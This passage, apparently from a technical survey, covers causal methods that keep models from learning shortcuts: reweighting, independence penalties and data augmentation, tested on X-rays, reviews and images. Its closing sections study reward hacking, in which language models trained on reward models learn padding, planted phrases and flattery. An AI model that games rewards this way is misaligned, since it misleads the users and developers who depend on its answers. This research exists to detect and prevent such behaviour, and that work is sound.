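A less restrictive option is to control which inputs the network may combine. Pros and Vitrià (2024), in *Neural Networks with Causal Graph Constraints*, give each direct cause of the outcome its own set of layers, which receives only that cause and the variables upstream of it. Another set receives all the direct causes. This prevents the first part of the network from combining variables that no mechanism in the graph combines. However, the later layers receive the outputs of all the sets, so they could still form some of these combinations.

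Pros and Vitrià designed the method for estimating treatment effects, and their results may not carry over to predicting labels. In simulations with little noise, the constraint reduced the error in estimates of individual treatment effects by 7% to 64%, depending on the scenario and the base model. With eight times as much noise, the change in error ranged from a 4% reduction to an 18% increase. They learned the graphs from the data, and suggest that so much noise makes real combinations harder to distinguish from spurious ones, so the constraint may discard useful information.

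### Penalties on learned effects

An expert may know how one input affects the outcome without being able to draw the whole graph. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, turn such knowledge into a penalty. The expert specifies the shape of the effect, for example that it is zero, always increasing or U-shaped. A curve g represents this shape. For each training example, the program compares the slope of the network's output f with the slope of g, and for a single input x the penalty is the average of

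max(0, |∂f/∂x − g′(x)| − ε),

where ε is a small tolerance. Comparing slopes means that the expert does not have to specify the absolute level of the outcome.

What the designer needs to know depends on the kind of effect. A controlled direct effect is the change in the output when one input changes and all the others stay fixed, so the designer needs to know only the shape of the effect. A total effect also includes changes that pass through other inputs, called mediators. Kancheti and colleagues give the example of predicting body mass index (BMI) from inputs that include the number of dogs a person owns and the miles they run each week. Dogs have no direct effect on BMI, but their owners may run more. With invented numbers, if each dog adds three miles a week and each mile lowers the predicted BMI by 0.1, the direct effect of a dog is zero and the total effect is −0.3. To enforce a total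 effect, the designer must know which inputs are mediators and how they respond, and must have measured any common causes of the input and its mediators. A natural direct effect, in which the mediators keep the values they would have had at a baseline level of the input, has the same requirements.

On real datasets without a known graph, Kancheti and colleagues could therefore enforce only controlled direct effects. One test used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and required race to have no direct effect. The average deviation from zero effect fell from 0.055 to 0.016 for the column that marks African American defendants, and the model's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 67.1%. On house prices in Boston, requirements on crime, pollution and the number of rooms lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 85.3%. On a dataset about cars' fuel consumption, the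 penalty lowered accuracy by about a percentage point when the team added a little noise to the test inputs, but raised it from 68.4% to 79.7% when they added the most noise.

These results show that the penalty changes the network's response as intended and lowers accuracy only slightly. The method assumes that the required effects are right, and the results do not test this assumption. The network can also still use proxies for race. Matching the true effects is suitable only for causal tasks, since in the lung-cancer example it would make the network ignore both columns.

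### New rows from old ones

A graph can also supply extra training data. If two columns are independent, any value of the first could have occurred with any value of the second, so if a table contains the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), we can add (0, 1) and (1, 0). Teshima and Sugiyama extended this idea in 2021 to conditional independences and to graphs with unrecorded common causes. *A Guide for Practical Use of ADMG Causal Data Augmentation* (2023) describes the method, in which each new row copies its value in each column from any one of the n original rows. This gives nᵈ candidates for a table with d columns, or ten billion for 100 rows and five columns. The method then weights the candidates by how plausible they are according to the graph and the data.

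Recombination leaves spurious paths open. In the X-ray example, the opacity and the marker are independent given the diagnosis, so we can create extra rows by swapping markers among patients with the same diagnosis. After the swap, the marker still matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the most accurate predictor still uses it. The extra rows only stop the model from learning chance associations between the opacity and the marker within each diagnosis.

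Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping*, criticise recombination on two grounds. Its weights depend on density estimates that are unstable and need tuning, and it ignores any arrow directions that the independences do not determine. Their own method works as follows:

1. For each column that has direct causes in the graph, fit a model that predicts it from those causes.
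2. Store the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values.
3. Build a new row in causal order. For a column without causes, draw a value from the original data. For any other column, predict the value from the causes already in the new row and add a randomly chosen residual.

The third step is valid if the noise in each column is additive and independent of the column's causes. For linear effects with Gaussian noise and a correct graph, Gajewski and colleagues prove that using the graph's independences lowers the expected error by an amount proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of original rows. Their method approaches this gain as it generates more rows. Only the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects contribute to this gain.

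Gajewski and colleagues tested the method on the Causal Chamber, a laboratory device with lights, sensors and polarisers whose causal graph is known from how it was built. With 100 training rows and the known graph, reshuffling residuals gave the lowest average error of any method. Its largest improvement on any one column was 0.227, and its largest deterioration 0.006. The gain shrank as the number of rows grew, as the theory predicts. Recombination did worse than no augmentation at every sample size, although the original 2021 work reported improvements, which they describe as moderate. They also cite a 2026 study by Bühler and colleagues on tabular foundation models, which are networks pre-trained on many tables. In that study, data generated from a causal graph improved fine-tuning when real data were scarce.

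The benefit was less reliable when an algorithm learned the graph from the same 100 rows. In this test, Gajewski and colleagues compared predictors trained only on generated rows with predictors trained on the original rows. Reshuffling residuals reduced the error on two of five datasets, the Causal Chamber (from 0.422 to 0.383) and a set of protein measurements (from 0.998 to 0.766). It increased the error slightly on two wine datasets and considerably on Boston house prices (from 0.364 to 0.457). Gajewski and colleagues say that missing and reversed arrows in learned graphs limit what the method can gain.

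## Images and text: reweighting and independence penalties

An image or a text has no column for the nuisance attribute, so the designer can't simply drop it. A pixel that shows part of a hospital's marker in one X-ray may show a rib in the next. Blanking out every area that reveals the hospital would leave little to diagnose from, since Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify its source. Text has the same problem, because a reviewer's sentiment can affect a review's adjectives, length and amount of detail. Graph surgery doesn't help either, because it needs a separate model for each named variable.

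Designers often have a record of V for each training example. A hospital's name may be in the image file's metadata, and the star rating posted with a review can serve as a proxy for its sentiment. The designer can then measure how strongly the predictions depend on V and train the model to reduce that dependence. The trained model takes only X as input, so V isn't needed when the model is used.

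The graph determines whether predictions should satisfy f(X) ⊥ V or f(X) ⊥ V | Y. An independence penalty adds a term to the training loss that measures how far the predictions violate this condition. Reweighting instead changes how much each training example counts.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Comparing average predictions can miss dependence. Suppose a model gives every patient at one hospital a 50% risk of pneumonia, while at another it gives half of the patients 10% and the other half 90%. Both averages are 50%, but the predictions depend on the hospital.

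Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions. For two groups of predictions with distributions P and Q, it is

MMD(P, Q) = max over ω in Ω of (average of ω under P − average of ω under Q),

where Ω is a set of functions. In other words, MMD is the largest gap between the two groups' averages that any function in Ω can produce. In the example, a function that is high near 50% and low near 10% and 90% would produce a gap.

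Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. For a standard choice of Ω, the squared MMD reduces to

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b),

where a and a′ are predictions from the first group, and b and b′ are predictions from the second. The similarity k(a, b) = exp(−γ(a − b)²) is 1 for equal predictions and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by γ. If both groups have the same distribution, predictions are as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is zero. With this k, it is zero only in that case.

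In the pneumonia example, suppose that predictors answer only "ill" or "healthy", and that γ is set so that the similarity of the two answers is 0.5. MMD² then equals the squared difference between the shares of patients called ill under the two markers. The marginal penalty, for f(X) ⊥ V, compares these shares across all patients. The conditional penalty, for f(X) ⊥ V | Y, compares them separately among ill patients and among healthy patients, then adds the two results.

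| Predictor | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X* alone | 0.23 | 0 |
| Follows the marker | 1 | 2 |
| Gives everyone the same answer | 0 | 0 |

The marginal penalty is wrong for this graph and penalises the predictor the designer wants. Both penalties are zero for a predictor whose output does not depend on its input, so neither is useful without the ordinary loss.

### The training procedure

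Training with a penalty takes five steps:

1. Derive the independence condition from the graph.
2. Draw a batch of training examples, compute the model's predictions and group them by V, or by V and Y if the condition includes the label.
3. Estimate MMD² between the groups.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the prediction error plus α × MMD², where α is the weight of the penalty.
5. Repeat the training with several values of α and γ, and choose among the resulting models.

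Designers can apply the independence penalty at different points in the network. Veitch and colleagues apply it to the final predictions. Makar and colleagues apply it to the representation (the values in an internal layer), because if the representation is independent of V, so is anything computed from it. Kaur and colleagues got better accuracy by applying it to the scores from which the network computes its final probabilities.

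The graph does not determine how large α should be. Veitch and colleagues tried values up to 128, and Makar and colleagues tried 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million. The network still relies on the shortcut if α is too small, and it can end up giving every input the same answer if α is too large.

The conditional penalty also needs large batches. In the pneumonia example, only 5% of the training images show an ill patient with the low-pneumonia marker. A batch of 16 images has a 44% chance of containing none, which would make the comparison among ill patients impossible. A batch of 1,024, the size Veitch and colleagues used, would contain about 51.

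### Reweighting

Reweighting multiplies each example's contribution to the loss by

u(y, v) = P(Y = y) P(V = v) / P(Y = y, V = v).

The numerator is how common the combination would be if the label and the attribute were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the pneumonia example, independence would put 25% of the patients in each of the four combinations of diagnosis and marker. The two combinations in which the marker and the diagnosis agree each contain 45% of the patients and get a weight of 0.25 / 0.45, or 0.56. The two in which they conflict each contain 5% and get a weight of 0.25 / 0.05, or 5. In the weighted data, the marker agrees with the diagnosis half the time, so it no longer helps predict the diagnosis.

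Makar and colleagues prove that, for graphs like this one, the best predictor on the weighted population uses only X* and is risk-invariant, provided that the image fully determines X* and every combination of V and Y occurs. With unlimited data, weighting would therefore be enough.

Reweighting makes the results noisier when data are limited. Of 1,000 X-rays, about 900 have a marker that agrees with the diagnosis and 100 have one that conflicts. After weighting, the 100 conflicting images carry half the total weight. A standard measure of the lost information is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The weights sum to 900 × 5/9 + 100 × 5 = 1,000, and their squares sum to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778 ≈ 360. The weighted data are about as informative as 360 equally weighted images, or 36%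 of the original number.

This makes any weighted average less precise. For a predictor that uses X* alone and is wrong in 20% of cases, the standard error of the estimated error rate rises from 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The same problem affects training, because a flexible network can lower its weighted loss by fitting peculiarities of the 100 conflicting images.

When both classes and both values of V are equally common and V agrees with Y in a share a of cases, the effective sample size after reweighting is 4a(1 − a) times the actual size. This is 64% of the actual size at 80% agreement, 19% at 95% and 4% at 99%. At 100%, there are no conflicting cases to reweight, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether a model uses the marker or the lung.

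### Why Makar and colleagues combine the two

The marginal penalty and the weights each fix a problem with the other. Without weights, the marginal penalty counts against the predictor that uses X* alone, as the 0.23 in the table shows. Weighting the data reduces that predictor's penalty to zero. The weights also add variance, which the penalty reduces by ruling out many predictors that might fit the conflicting images by chance, while keeping the right one.

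Makar and colleagues work out the size of this benefit for linear models. Let Δ be the average difference between inputs with the two values of V in the weighted population, for instance between images with a water background and images with a land background. If the MMD is at most τ, the part of the model's coefficients that lies along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. With n training examples from a population where V and Y are independent, the complexity of the models under consideration, which limits how much they can overfit, is at most

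- A√(B∥² + B⊥²)/√n with a limit A on the length of the coefficient vector alone;
- (A·B∥ + τB⊥/‖Δ‖)/√n with the penalty as well.

Here B⊥ is the maximum size of the input's component along Δ, and B∥ is the maximum size of the rest. If τ is zero and the background dominates the image, so that B⊥ is three times B∥, the penalty cuts the bound by 68%. Without the penalty, the same reduction would take ten times as many images. These are upper bounds for linear models, so a deep network may gain less.

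A small MMD also limits how much a shift can increase the loss. Makar and colleagues prove that if the MMD in the weighted population is at most τ, the loss after any change in P(V | Y) exceeds the loss in that population by less than 2τ. But the proof assumes that the representation determines the label exactly, so it doesn't apply to an opacity that is misleading in 20% of cases.

Weights also help the designer choose a model. The model that follows the marker scores higher on ordinary held-out data, but on weighted held-out data it scores 50%, while the model that uses only X* scores 80%. The designer can therefore detect the shortcut without images from a new hospital.

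However, a network can overfit the penalty as well as the labels, and its MMD on the training data then understates its dependence on V. For this reason, Makar and colleagues select models in two steps. They first compute the weighted MMD on five held-out portions of the data and discard every model whose average differs significantly from zero. Of the remaining models, they keep the one with the best weighted performance. A model that still depends on V can pass the first step if the test is too weak to detect the dependence.

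### Matched and mismatched penalties on text

In 2021, Veitch and colleagues tested the marginal and conditional penalties without reweighting. They used BERT, an early pre-trained language model, and trained it further for each task.

In the first experiment, the task was to predict from the text of an Amazon review whether its rating, Y, was high or low. A coin flip for each review set an artificial attribute, V, which determined which of two meaningless endings was attached to common words such as "the". Swapping the endings gives an exact counterfactual, the same review with the other value of V. The reviews were then resampled so that V and Y agreed in only 30% of cases, which made the endings informative about the rating. The conditional penalty is the right one here because the rating causes the text.

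Here, enforcing an independence condition did make individual predictions more stable. With the conditional penalty, the swap changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews, and accuracy fell little on data like the training data. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties reduced accuracy.

For a more natural test, they used the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment, V, and set up two tasks:

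- In the causal task, the model predicts whether a review got many "helpful" votes. The team set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews to control how strongly sentiment went with the label. This makes the label depend directly on sentiment, which is not quite confounding, but the graph still implies f(X) ⊥ V.
- In the anti-causal task, the model predicts whether the product has the tag "Clothing". The team created the association by selecting reviews, so the condition is f(X) ⊥ V | Y.

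To approximate counterfactuals, they swapped positive and negative adjectives. This leaves other effects of sentiment, such as the amount of detail, unchanged. In both tasks, the matching penalty made the predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive, much as the wrong condition encouraged use of the marker in the pneumonia example.

The matching penalty also gave the best results under distribution shift. V and Y agreed in 30% of the training cases, and the accuracy of unpenalised models fell sharply as agreement rose in the test data. At 80% agreement, the unpenalised model of helpful votes did worse than guessing. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data because they no longer benefited from the association between V and Y.

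The last test used MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs behind the earlier example of negation words. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the six combinations of label and negation. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the weight on the penalty was too large, the model gave every pair the same answer, and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

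### Birds and chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues (2022) tested their combined method on photographs of gulls and warblers pasted onto water and land backgrounds. The model had to identify the type of bird, and in training the background matched the bird in 90% of images. Of the methods compared, the combined method performed best when this match changed, especially when it changed a lot. When the team removed one component at a time, the weighted penalty mattered most, followed by the two-step selection. An unweighted marginal penalty gave a predictor that was fairly stable but performed poorly.

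The team also trained models on data where the background was unrelated to the bird. The penalty still improved the results, as the linear theory predicts, but the team had picked a small set of backgrounds for clarity. With the full, noisier set, the methods performed about equally well on unrelated backgrounds, so this extra benefit depends on V having a clear and consistent effect on the image.

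A second experiment used real chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the nuisance attribute. The team left out women without pneumonia until 90% of the women in the training data were ill and 90% of the men were not. Women without pneumonia made up 2.5% of the images, which gives them a weight of 7. The effective sample size is 43% of the actual number of images. In the shifted test data, sex was unrelated to the diagnosis. The table shows average AUC over five runs, with standard errors in brackets.

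| Training method | Same association as in training | Sex unrelated to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 (0.063) | 0.62 (0.066) |
| Weights alone | 0.86 (0.010) | 0.69 (0.019) |
| Marginal penalty, no weights | 0.75 (0.033) | 0.70 (0.013) |
| Conditional penalty, no weights | 0.73 (0.050) | 0.71 (0.024) |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 (0.007) | 0.75 (0.006) |

The improvement over ordinary training, from 0.62 to 0.75, probably overstates the value of the method. Ordinary training should do best on data like the training data, where the shortcut works, but it scored far below weighting on such data and varied widely between runs. This suggests that those networks were poorly trained. Weighting alone is a fairer baseline. Adding the penalty to it raised AUC under shift by 0.06, about three standard errors, and barely reduced performance on data like the training data.

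The conditional penalty is also valid for this graph but did worse than the combination. Makar and colleagues attribute this to small batches, since the penalty has to compare groups within each diagnosis. In the bird task, their method was far more accurate than the conditional penalty with batches of 16. Veitch and colleagues may have had better results with the conditional penalty because their batches were 64 times as large.

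### Several attributes at once

Real data often contain more than one shortcut. In 2022, Kaur and colleagues introduced Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM) to handle several attributes together. The designer states how each attribute relates to the label, and CACM adds a penalty for each attribute based on the independence condition that this relationship implies. Each penalty sums the MMD over all pairs of the attribute's values, separately for each label and environment where the condition requires it. The number of comparisons grows quickly. With two environments, five labels and five attribute values, there are 100 comparisons among 50 groups, and a batch of 256 images has only about five per group.

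They compared CACM with ordinary training and 14 other methods on three sets of images:

- Handwritten digits, where colour went with the label in training but mostly against it in the test, and the digits were rotated by a new angle.
- Small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, where lighting went with the category only in training and the camera angle varied independently.
- Birds on land and water backgrounds, to which the team added weather effects.

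The table gives accuracy in per cent, and for the birds worst-group accuracy.

| Images | What changed | Ordinary training | Best other method | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Digits | Rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Digits | Both | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys | Lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Toys | Camera angle | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Toys | Both | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
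| Birds | Background | 66.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Birds | Background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

CACM helped most against attributes that were correlated with the label. Several methods did about equally well against rotation and camera angle, which were independent of the label. When both kinds of attribute changed at once, CACM's accuracy on the digits was only slightly better than guessing between the two classes, but ordinary training did far worse than guessing.

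To measure how much a wrong independence condition hurts a model, Kaur and colleagues trained models on the images of toys with four different penalties for lighting. In this dataset, the label causes the lighting and each environment contains different toys, so the correct condition holds both the label and the environment fixed.

| What the penalty holds fixed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.7% |
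| The environment | 76.2% |
| The label | 79.7% |
| The label and the environment | 85.4% |

A designer who knew the relation between lighting and label but overlooked the difference between the toys would have lost almost six points of accuracy. Holding the environment fixed made little difference on the digits (70.4% against 69.7%), where every environment draws on the same kinds of digits. When the team also swapped the roles of lighting and camera angle in the test with both changes, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%. That drop is about two standard errors, and it left accuracy close to the 64.0% of ordinary training.

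With well-chosen penalty weights, even the wrong penalties for lighting beat ordinary training, which scored 65.5%. But when the team increased the weight of a penalty that held only the environment fixed, accuracy dropped below 40%, while the correct penalty gave stable results at every weight they tried.

Kaur and colleagues chose the weights for all methods using validation data that followed the test distribution. The accuracies are therefore higher than a designer without labelled data from the place of use should expect. A wrong condition could also do more harm in practice, because such a designer might choose a weight at which the harm is serious. CACM also had an advantage on the digits and toys, since the other methods did not receive the colour or lighting labels. When the team gave the other methods both attributes in the bird task, the best of them reached 57.7%, still well below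 CACM.

### When nobody recorded the attribute

All of these methods need a record of V. Jiang and Veitch replace it with data from several environments in which the association between V and Y differs. For each environment e, they train a predictor of the form

fᵉ(X) = g(X) + Mᵉh(X),

where g and h are the same everywhere and only the coefficients Mᵉ vary. With X-rays from several regions, g should learn the evidence from the lung, h should learn to recognise the marker, and Mᵉ should reflect how informative the marker is in region e. In the anti-causal graph, the lung and the marker are independent given the diagnosis, so the training adds a penalty for dependence between g and h among patients with the same diagnosis.

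Full conditional independence is hard to measure, so the penalty is based only on the correlation between g and h within each diagnosis. Jiang and Veitch acknowledge that g and h may not separate as intended. If they do, the designer can use g alone in a new region, or adapt the model by refitting only its last layer on a few labelled images.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses the same gap for pre-trained models. It describes a way to find and remove spurious correlations without labels for them, and reports better results than earlier methods on real fine-tuning tasks.

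### Large pre-trained models

The networks in the studies by Veitch, Makar and Kaur are small by current standards, and larger models might rely less on shortcuts. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that classify an image by finding the best-matching caption, without any training for the task. In the hardest test, the models had to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object could be misleading. Across the models, size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ordinary images, but 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on the cars.

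The amount and quality of training data were better guides, with a correlation of 0.41 for amount on the cars. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The models also differed in other ways, but among those with similar designs, larger and filtered datasets still gave better results. Further training may also help. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that fine-tuning large vision-language models on synthetic examples of spurious correlations made them more robust to patterns they had not seen.

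In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) start from the same anti-causal graph as Makar and colleagues but leave the trained classifier unchanged. In one example, the classifier predicts a person's occupation from a biography, and V is gender. A second model rewrites each biography once for every value of V, changing only names and pronouns. The method then averages the classifier's predictions over the versions.

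In the X-ray example, the best training-set predictor gives an image with an opacity a 97% probability of pneumonia with the high-pneumonia marker and 31% with the low one. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 64%, whichever marker the original image had, while the correct probability given the opacity alone is 80%. For an image without an opacity, the average is 36% and the correct probability is 20%. Equal weights therefore rank the patients correctly but give probabilities that are too close to 50%. Matton and colleagues prove that the ranking is always correct under their assumptions.

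To get the probabilities right, the model must weight each version by how often its value of V accompanies the genuine signal in the training data. In the example, 74% of images with an opacity have the high-pneumonia marker, and 0.74 × 97% + 0.26 × 31% gives the correct 80%. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability that the language model assigns to each rewritten text. This works only if those probabilities match the training data and the rewritten versions sound equally natural. Their full method checks unlabelled texts for signs of problems and uses equal weights if it finds any. In tests with six language models on two classification benchmarks, it outperformed other methods that need no retraining, and in many cases it performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data in which V and Y were unrelated.

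*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) instead uses pairs of training prompts that differ in demographic details, and equalises the expected rewards for the model's responses to the two prompts. The team built about 2,500 pairs and labelled each by whether the details affect what a correct response requires. These labels record the designer's decision about which paths to permit for each pair. The team reports more consistent responses with no loss of quality.

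Some attributes are hard to edit in isolation. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of turning a response of length 100 into a counterfactual one of length 50. The paper therefore returns to independence penalties and applies them to reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Length is one of the nuisance attributes.

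## Reward models and agents

Developers of chat assistants train them partly on human judgments. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)),

so equal scores mean even odds and a two-point lead means about 88%. The developers then use the scores to steer a language model. They can train it to write answers that score highly, or have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, they may end up with answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

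### The graph behind a preference

The input X is the prompt and the two answers, and the label Y is the recorded preference. The genuine signal X* consists of the qualities that should decide the choice, such as correctness and relevance to the prompt. V is a feature that should not decide it, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user. The task is causal because raters read the answers before they choose.

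Length can predict the preference in at least three ways:

- Raters may simply like long answers (length → preference). This path may be perfectly stable, but the designer blocks it because an assistant should be useful, not long-winded.
- Some writers may produce answers that are both better and longer (length ← writer → quality → preference). Length then predicts the preference even if no rater cares about it.
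- Complete answers need more words (length ← completeness → preference). The reward model should count completeness but not the words themselves.

Fokoué simulated a case like the second, in which a hidden variable affects both quality and length. Length had no effect on the preference, but a regression on length and estimated quality still gave length a weight of about 0.53, so padding an answer would have raised its predicted reward.

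Independence penalties cause problems in the third case. Suppose that half of the answers are complete, and that 80% of the complete answers and 20% of the incomplete ones are long. A reward model that scores only completeness gives a high score to 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones. Its scores are statistically dependent on length in the data, although padding an answer would not change them, so a penalty that enforces f(X) ⊥ V would apply to this model.

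The graph may also need a node for the user. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that when the same people write the prompts and give the feedback, their hidden goals influence both. For example, programmers may ask mostly about code and also prefer terse answers. A reward model could then learn that terse answers suit questions about code, which would be wrong for a beginner who asks the same question. The paper recommends deliberately varying such factors when collecting preferences, because changes to the network can only partly solve the problem.

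### Why optimisation magnifies a small reliance

Suppose a reward model gives one point for a correct answer and 0.1 points for every 100 words. If the answers in a typical pair differ by 50 words, length contributes only 0.05 points and almost never outweighs correctness, so the reward model does well on held-out pairs. But a language model trained on these scores can gain 1.5 points by adding 1,500 words, more than it would gain by being correct. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. This limits how far it drifts towards longer answers, but the reward model still favours them.

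Choosing the answer that a reward model scores highest has a similar effect without any training. Suppose 5% of a language model's answers begin with a stock phrase, and the reward model gives the phrase a tiny bonus. If the answers would otherwise score equally, the highest-scoring one begins with the phrase whenever at least one of them does. That happens in 34% of cases with eight answers (1 − 0.95⁸) and in 96% with 64.

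### Training on counterfactual pairs

A designer can add training examples that contradict the shortcut, instead of penalising dependence on V. In counterfactual data augmentation, someone changes one attribute of an example, leaves the rest alone, and labels the result correctly. In a film review, changing "a moving story" to "a dull story" turns a positive example into a negative one. The actors' names and the length are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain the difference in label. Kaushik and colleagues applied this method to text classification in 2020.

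Pairs of this kind can teach a reward model both what to respond to and what to ignore. The better answer wins if the two differ only in a quality that matters, and the label is a tie if they differ only in a nuisance attribute. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses such examples to counter specific biases of preference models, and notes that untargeted edits can be ineffective because they are not diverse enough.

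### Recombining prompts and answers

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, get their extra examples without editing anything. In the causal graph they drew themselves, a "contextual signal" depends on the prompt and both answers, while an "artifact" depends on the answers alone. They want a reward model in which only the contextual signal affects the preference. They also show that it may be impossible to tell the two apart from ordinary training data, for instance if they are perfectly correlated.

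Their method adds to each prompt the answers that belong to two other, randomly chosen prompts. It labels the new pairs by three rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the human choice stands.
- If only one belongs to it, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to it, the result is a tie.

This gives 14 new pairs per prompt, eight with a winner and six ties. An answer full of bold type now wins under its own prompt and loses under another, so bold type no longer helps a model that ignores the prompt to pick the winner in the new pairs. To save computation, the team took a random half of the new pairs and kept those that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong. Adding these to the original 700,000 pairs made 2.4 million in total.

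Training on these pairs is not guaranteed to remove the arrow from artifact to preference, although Liu and colleagues say it does. A reward model could first check which answers fit the prompt and, if both do, choose the longer one. This rule agrees with every new pair, since none of them has two answers that fit the prompt. Using length would also still improve the model's accuracy on the original data, where the longer answer was chosen about 60% of the time.

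The method reduced the preference for length in practice. The team trained a language model on answer pairs ranked by each reward model and compared its answers with GPT-4's. The answers averaged 2,416 characters and won 41.1% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model, compared with 1,723 characters and 43.3% with the robust one. After a statistical correction for length, the win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary model and 52.5% with the robust one, so most of the gain came from answers that did about as well with fewer words. ODIN, an older method that targets only length, reached 48.3% on the corrected measure and did slightly better than the robust model on another benchmark, which suggests that length was the main artifact in these data.

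In a more direct test, the team planted an artifact by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. They added the same phrase to between 5% and 50% of new answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The robust model picked answers with the phrase less often.

### Penalising dependence on a named feature

*Beyond Reward Hacking* requires the designer to name the nuisance attribute, V. The team's causal graph, in which V affects both the text X and the recorded preference, implies that the reward model f(X) should be independent of V. They enforce this with a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty. For length, they sort the answers into bins and compare every pair of bins. Their graph has no arrow from completeness to length, so if more complete answers are longer, the penalty may also suppress some of the genuine signal.

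They also tried a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. They justify it on practical grounds, but it doesn't follow from the graph, where the preference is a collider between quality and V.

The results do not show which version is better. In a test of flattery, the team added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen answer with 80% probability and the rejected answer with 20% probability. They trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. However, the user in these prompts always suggested the correct answer, so agreeing was accurate. The test measured the use of a phrase, and a model that stops using it might still give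 in to users who are wrong.

Another experiment turned sentiment classification into a preference task, with the correct classification as the chosen answer. The team filtered the reviews so that every positive one mentioned a certain concept, such as acting. The table shows averages over three concepts in film reviews. The bias measure is zero for a model whose errors do not depend on the concept, and the averages use its absolute value.

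| Reward model | Accuracy on reviews that mention the concept | Size of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| Unconditional penalty | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| Conditional penalty | 57.6% | 6.2 |

The conditional penalty removed the most bias but reduced accuracy to near chance. But on restaurant reviews, it did well on both measures, with accuracy above 97% for all three concepts. The team leaves explaining this difference to future work. A designer who wants to use the penalty would have to try both versions and measure accuracy and bias.

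### Editing answers along rubrics

Nobody can list every irrelevant feature of a text. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, therefore start from the qualities that should matter, on the assumption that there are far fewer of them. Their method, CROME, works as follows:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a given question, such as factual accuracy.
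2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse and to change as little else as possible. The better version wins.
3. The program attaches the same two texts to an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original data.

For a tie, the loss is the average of the losses for either answer winning, which is smallest when the two scores are equal.

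Srivastava and colleagues drew the general graph, in which only the relevant qualities affect the true reward, but a language model identifies those qualities. This saves the designer a lot of work, but it also leaves the central decision to the language model. If that model is biased toward long answers and lists "thoroughness" as a quality, CROME will train the reward model to have the same bias.

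When the language model rewrites an answer to make it clearer, it may also make it longer, and the reward model then learns from the step 2 pair that longer answers are better. Step 3 addresses this by placing both versions under an unrelated question. Both are useless there, so they tie, and the reward model learns that length alone does not raise the score. However, it could still score longer answers higher among those that fit the question, as with recombined prompts.

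A variant closes this gap in principle. The language model rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content but keep its own style, so both answers fit the question, and the pair is labeled a tie. This variant did best on reWordBench, which tests reward models on answers changed in ways that preserve their meaning, such as by paraphrasing or adding comments. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with a known winner. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten content never matches the winner's perfectly, so some of the ties are wrong.

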